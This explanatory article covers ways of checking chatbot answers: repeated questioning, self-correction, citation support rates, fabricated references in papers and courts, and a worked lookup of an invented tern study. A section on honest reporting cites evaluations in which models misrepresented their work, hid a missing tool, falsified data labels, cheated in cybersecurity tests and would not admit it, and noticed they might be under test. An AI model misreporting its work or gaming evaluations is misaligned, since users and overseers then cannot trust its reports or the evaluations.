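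VeriFY removed many wrong answers, but also some right ones. Altinisik and colleagues summarise the loss of recall (here, the share of known answers that the model still gives) as 0.4% to 5.7%, but the detailed trivia results show a larger loss. Across all eight models and both versions of masking, between 4.5 and 9.2 previously right answers per 100 questions became refusals. For Gemma 2 9B, these made up about 29% of refusals after training. A refusal from the trained model is therefore a reason to look the answer up, but not good evidence that the model's first guess was wrong.

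The original Gemma 2 9B did almost as well as VeriFY when it declined to answer whenever it failed an ordinary agreement check, with 74.0 right answers and 11.3 wrong ones per 100 questions. VeriFY's main advantage for that model is that it avoids the repeated sampling. The agreement check worked much worse for the smallest Qwen and Llama models, which often failed to judge whether their own answers agreed.

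VeriFY probably also misses errors that the model repeats, which is the agreement check's main weakness. Altinisik and colleagues discarded every trace in which the first answer was wrong but the second agreed with it, to avoid giving the model conflicting lessons. The remaining traces therefore contain no examples of the model doubting a repeated error and declining to answer, as it should if "Halvorsen" comes back in step 4.

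The benefit was smaller on other sets of questions. After Gemma 2 9B was trained on trivia, 88% of the answers it still gave to new trivia questions were right. On three other sets, that figure rose from 44–54% before training to 54–62% after.

One result supports the idea that a model has to learn from its own mistakes. Qwen2.5 7B refused more than a quarter of the trivia questions after training on traces it had helped to produce, but only 0.3% after training on traces from Gemma 2 9B. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that model families represent uncertainty differently inside the network, so training on examples of one model's uncertainty doesn't teach another model when to be uncertain.

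### How honestly newer models report their work

Tests of 2026 models mostly concern what a model did, such as whether it ran a check, rather than whether it invented a fact. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave the problem unmentioned.

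These are OpenAI's own tests of two finished models, so they don't show which part of the training caused the difference. They also involve failures the model can find in its context, such as a missing search result. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but inventing fewer facts doesn't necessarily make a model better at reporting the ones it still invents.

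The same system card includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But when asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims or withheld corrections. Apollo cautions against relying on the low rate of misbehaviour, partly because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

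The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their own cheating in cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is against the task's rules or outside the task's scope. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described the action but said it was allowed, and may have misunderstood the rules. AISI concludes that asking the model is not a reliable way to detect cheating.

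A more specific question can help when the answer is in the context. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 artificial logs of an agent's work. Each log ended with a question that depended on a database query whose results had never come back. The model had to answer the question and fill in a record, either listing unresolved items or declaring that there were none. This self-report relied on instructions alone, without confession training. For 71 of the 100 logs, the model declared in the record that nothing was unresolved.

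When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any request had left missing data, it said yes for all 110 logs that he checked. All of those logs did have missing data, so the result shows that the model could find the problem when the question pointed to it, but not whether it would raise false alarms. In the main experiment, the missing data appeared in the record only when it also appeared in the answer beside it, so the record added no disclosure.

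Rocchia also tried adding the instruction "Be honest in your response," which reduced the number of answers that omitted the problem from 73 to 9 out of 100. Most of the other 91 mentioned it only as a caveat and still answered from the older, incomplete data. Another language model classified the answers. Rocchia checked 48 of its classifications and agreed in 46 cases about whether the answer mentioned the problem at all.

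This is another reason to ask whether the model looked up the article in the tern reference, rather than asking "Are there any problems with your answer?" But a leading question can also produce a false admission. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned models about hidden goals that training had planted in them. A control model with no planted goal still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, and its details depended largely on the question.

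## Outside sources, and how to combine the checks

Every check described so far, except asking another company's model, uses only what one model already contains. A library catalogue, a court record or the article itself holds information from outside the model, so it can settle a question the model learned nothing about.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, argue this formally for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a general pattern. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model and Y its final output. Without outside sources, Y depends on A only through M, however long the model thinks, so

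I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If training gave the model no information about who studied terns and road noise, the right-hand side is zero and every answer is a guess. But a first answer doesn't always use everything the model has learned. ChatGPT could state Clinton's birthplace after wrongly listing her as born in New York, so a further question can help when the fact is in the weights.

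### Correcting an answer without feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Reviews stopped by an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
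| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

In the last column, the researchers stopped the reviews as soon as the answer was right, as some earlier studies had done. This keeps the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and a model that gets another try only when it is wrong will improve by luck alone. Users can't apply this rule when they don't already know the right answer.

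Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise its own answers works in general. It did work on tasks unusually suited to the method, such as lists whose items the model can check separately. Reliable outside feedback also helped. They warn that a comparison is unfair if only the correction step can use a search engine, since search might have improved the first answer just as much. This is a reason for users to turn on search before asking the original question.

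Newer models gain more from reviewing their answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found that their average score rose on every test. The gains were largest on logic problems in which a model can check its solution against the stated conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 75.6% to 93.6%.

The results were less convincing on expert-level multiple-choice questions, which depend more on knowledge. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0%, but for every 100 questions, it corrected 15 wrong answers and changed 8.5 of its 13.5 right answers to wrong ones. A model that changes most of its right answers on a second look was probably guessing at many of them.

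Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help with recall either. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 reasoning models, now mostly superseded, on factual questions and varied how long they reasoned. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one right answer, the share that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got wrong rose by 25 percentage points as its reasoning grew more than eightfold. About 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but mainly because it declined to answer more often.

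Search helps much more on such questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is near the ceiling because about 3% of the benchmark's answers are wrong. Search and self-questioning may also work well together. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Joseph (2025) got better results on engineering questions by combining the two than by using either alone, though only with small or old models.

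### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so researchers check it in three steps:

1. Split the text into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
2. Find a source for each claim, starting with the one the text cites.
3. Read the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

The third step catches errors that the second one misses. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists and the citation was correct, but it requires SimpleQA's answers not to change over time.

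Reading only the search results is risky for the same reason. An earlier automatic checker called SAFE relied on the short extracts that Google displays. Fan and colleagues point out that an extract may leave out the passage that supports a true claim, or contain an ambiguous phrase that seems to confirm a false one. In their comparison, SAFE agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on whether sources supported claims, and their own software, which opens the full text, agreed 88% of the time.

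The two annotators agreed on 92.5% of these judgements, so whether a source supports a claim is sometimes debatable. They needed about ten hours for just over 120 claims, or roughly five minutes each. Few users will spend that long on every sentence, which is the main reason to consider faster checks.

A chatbot can help read a source if the user pastes it in. However, *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy depends on how the prompt presents the evidence. It makes sense to paste the relevant passage instead of the whole document, and to ask for the exact sentence that supports the claim so that the user can find it in the original.

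### Working links that don't support the claim

Chatbots with search usually provide links, and these now nearly always work. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports using web search. Their software paired each claim with its link and opened the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for five of the models.

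| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An unsupported claim may still be true, because the judge also marked claims as unsupported when the page didn't mention them. The method may also overcount unsupported claims. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every sentence before it that had no link of its own, including some that the link may not have been meant to support.

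Other tests found higher rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The true rate for any particular chatbot is therefore uncertain, but even at 94%, the cited page does not support about one claim in 17.

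More searching made the problem worse, so a long list of links doesn't mean an answer is reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% at the lowest limit to 17% at the highest, although at least 97% of the links worked throughout. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different pages as they collect more of them.

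### Invented references in papers and court filings

Some invented references pass every check before publication. Topaz and colleagues, in a *Lancet* study described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 17 fabricated references in the 2026 proceedings of a computing education conference, up from 3 the year before. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 computational linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025 with at least one fabricated reference.

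Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from three preprint servers and a journal archive. Some real references can't be matched to any database, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched titles since chatbots became common. They estimate that papers in these collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025, a projection from data up to August. In August, an estimated 0.2% to 1.9% of references were invented, depending on the collection. These rates are a poor guide to how often chatbots invent references, since authors could remove invented ones before sharing their papers.

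They also followed 2,241 preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions. Finding a reference in another paper's bibliography therefore doesn't prove that it exists. When invented references name real researchers, those researchers tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. A well-known expert's name is therefore also weak evidence that a reference is real.

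The same problem has grown in the courts since *Mata v. Avianca*. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) reports more than 2,000 decisions worldwide involving material fabricated by AI, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. Her figures come from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. According to his *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database mainly covers decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, so fabrications that nobody noticed are missing.

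Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 errors. In 53% the case didn't exist, in 26% the filing misdescribed a real case, and in 20% it quoted words that weren't in the judge's opinion. If these figures are right, checking only whether each case exists would miss nearly half of the errors.

### Which check to use for which claim

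The table lists suggestions for handling different types of claim. For anything that affects someone's health, money or legal position, the user should go straight to an outside source.

| Type of claim | Is asking again worth it? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | No, unless the list is too long to look up | Publisher's page, library catalogue or court database |
| Quotation | No | The original text |
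| Number or date | Yes for a calculation; otherwise one or two blind questions if little depends on it | The original table, report or record |
| Common knowledge | One blind question in a fresh session | An encyclopedia, if the answer is surprising or may have changed |
| Obscure fact | Two or three blind questions, only to look for disagreement | A specialist work, even if the answers agree |
| What the model did | One specific question, to find the right place in the log | The log of searches, files and commands |

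If a search for a reference's title finds nothing, the user should try part of the title, then the author and subject. In the study by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 4.9% of references failed the first search, but the share fell to 1.5% after the software removed non-academic sources and corrected titles it had misread. If the work exists, the user still has to read the part that is supposed to support the claim.

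Legal references need one more step, because a real decision may have been overturned. Hicks recommends finding the case with the free Citation Lookup on CourtListener, which her organisation runs. To see if the case is still good law, she recommends a citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision. The equivalent for a scientific article is to look for a correction or retraction on the publisher's page.

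A user can check a quotation by searching the original text for a few of its distinctive words. Asking the model again is a poor check because a model that has learned a popular misquotation may repeat it in every session.

A model can often correct a calculation by doing it again, although a spreadsheet is more reliable. For a statistic such as an unemployment rate, two sessions may give the same number, but only the source will show which year, country and definition it refers to.

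Asking again works best for common knowledge, because the model has probably learned the fact and an error is more likely to be a slip. The exceptions are popular myths and anything that may have changed since training. When no source is available for an obscure fact, disagreement between sessions is a good reason to leave the claim out, but agreement isn't a good reason to keep it.

A log can show the chatbot's searches, the pages it opened, and what a program returned. It can't show whether the model remembered a name from training or made it up, so the user should look up a claim the chatbot made without searching, just like any other claim.

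### A worked example with two checks

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 80 true and 20 invented. Suppose also that when the user asks each question again in a fresh session, the new answer agrees with the old one for 90% of the true claims and 30% of the invented ones.

| | Agrees | Disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claims | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| True claims | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

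The answers agree on 78 claims, of which 6 are invented, so agreement lowers the chance that a claim is invented from 20% to about 8%. Of the 22 claims on which they disagree, 14 are invented, or about 64%, so the user should look up those 22 first.

Suppose the user runs a second check on the 78 claims that passed. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it again passes 90% of the true claims (64.8) and 30% of the invented ones (1.8). The chance that a claim that passes both checks is invented falls to 1.8/66.6, or about 3%.

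But the six inventions that passed the first check are the ones that the model repeated, so a second check that relies on the same weights will probably pass most of them too. If it passes 80% of them (4.8) and still passes 90% of the true claims, the chance that a claim passing both checks is invented is 4.8/69.6, or about 7%. The second check has then barely lowered that chance, and it has cast doubt on seven true claims.

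There is some evidence on how strongly errors recur. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors on four sets of estimation questions. The correlation between the errors in two answers was 0.73 to 0.91 when both came from the same model, and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. If r is this correlation and all answers have the same error variance, then

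variance of the average of n answers = variance of one answer × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Errors in repeated answers from one model correlated at r = 0.91, so averaging ten of those answers removes only about 8% of the error variance. Errors from different models on the same questions correlated at r = 0.59, so averaging ten models' answers removes about 37%. These were small models estimating quantities, so the numbers don't apply to references, but they support asking a different model instead of asking the same one again.

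Many models can give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

An outside source can be a much better check because its errors have little to do with the model's. Suppose all 100 claims are references, and that a catalogue search finds 95% of the real ones and wrongly matches 2% of the invented ones to other works. The search alone would pass 76 real references and an average of 0.4 invented ones, so the chance that a reference is invented falls from 20% to about 0.5% once it passes. That is lower than two independent rounds of asking again would achieve, so it rarely makes sense to question a chatbot about a reference that the user can look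 up.

### Looking up the tern study

The answer about the terns contains at least six claims: that an article with that title exists, that Halvorsen wrote it, that it appeared in 2011, that it appeared in the *Journal of Shoreline Ecology*, that it found road noise affects where terns nest, and that it was the first study to find this.

The user should start with the title, since the other claims depend on it. A search for the exact words finds nothing, because the article doesn't exist. The user then searches for the journal in a library catalogue, which has no record of it either. Finally, the user searches for "Halvorsen" with "tern" and "noise", in case the chatbot misremembered a real article. This search also finds nothing, so the user has good grounds to delete the reference.

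Asking the chatbot again would have been less useful. The 20% in the worked example is an average over many claims, and a very specific reference given from memory is more likely to be invented. If the chance of invention starts at 50%, getting "Halvorsen" a second time lowers it only to 25% at the same rates. If further training has made that name the model's standard guess, the repeated answer lowers the chance even less.

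The original question is still open. The user can search a publication index for terns, nesting and traffic noise, or ask a chatbot with search to suggest articles and then open each one. If this turns up a real article about noise near a tern colony, the user still has to check that the noise came from a road and that the researchers measured where the birds nested, not, say, how many chicks survived.

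The word "first" is the hardest part to confirm, because an article can't show that nobody had done the work earlier. A review of research on noise and seabirds might settle it. Without one, the user can call the article "an early study" or describe what it found.
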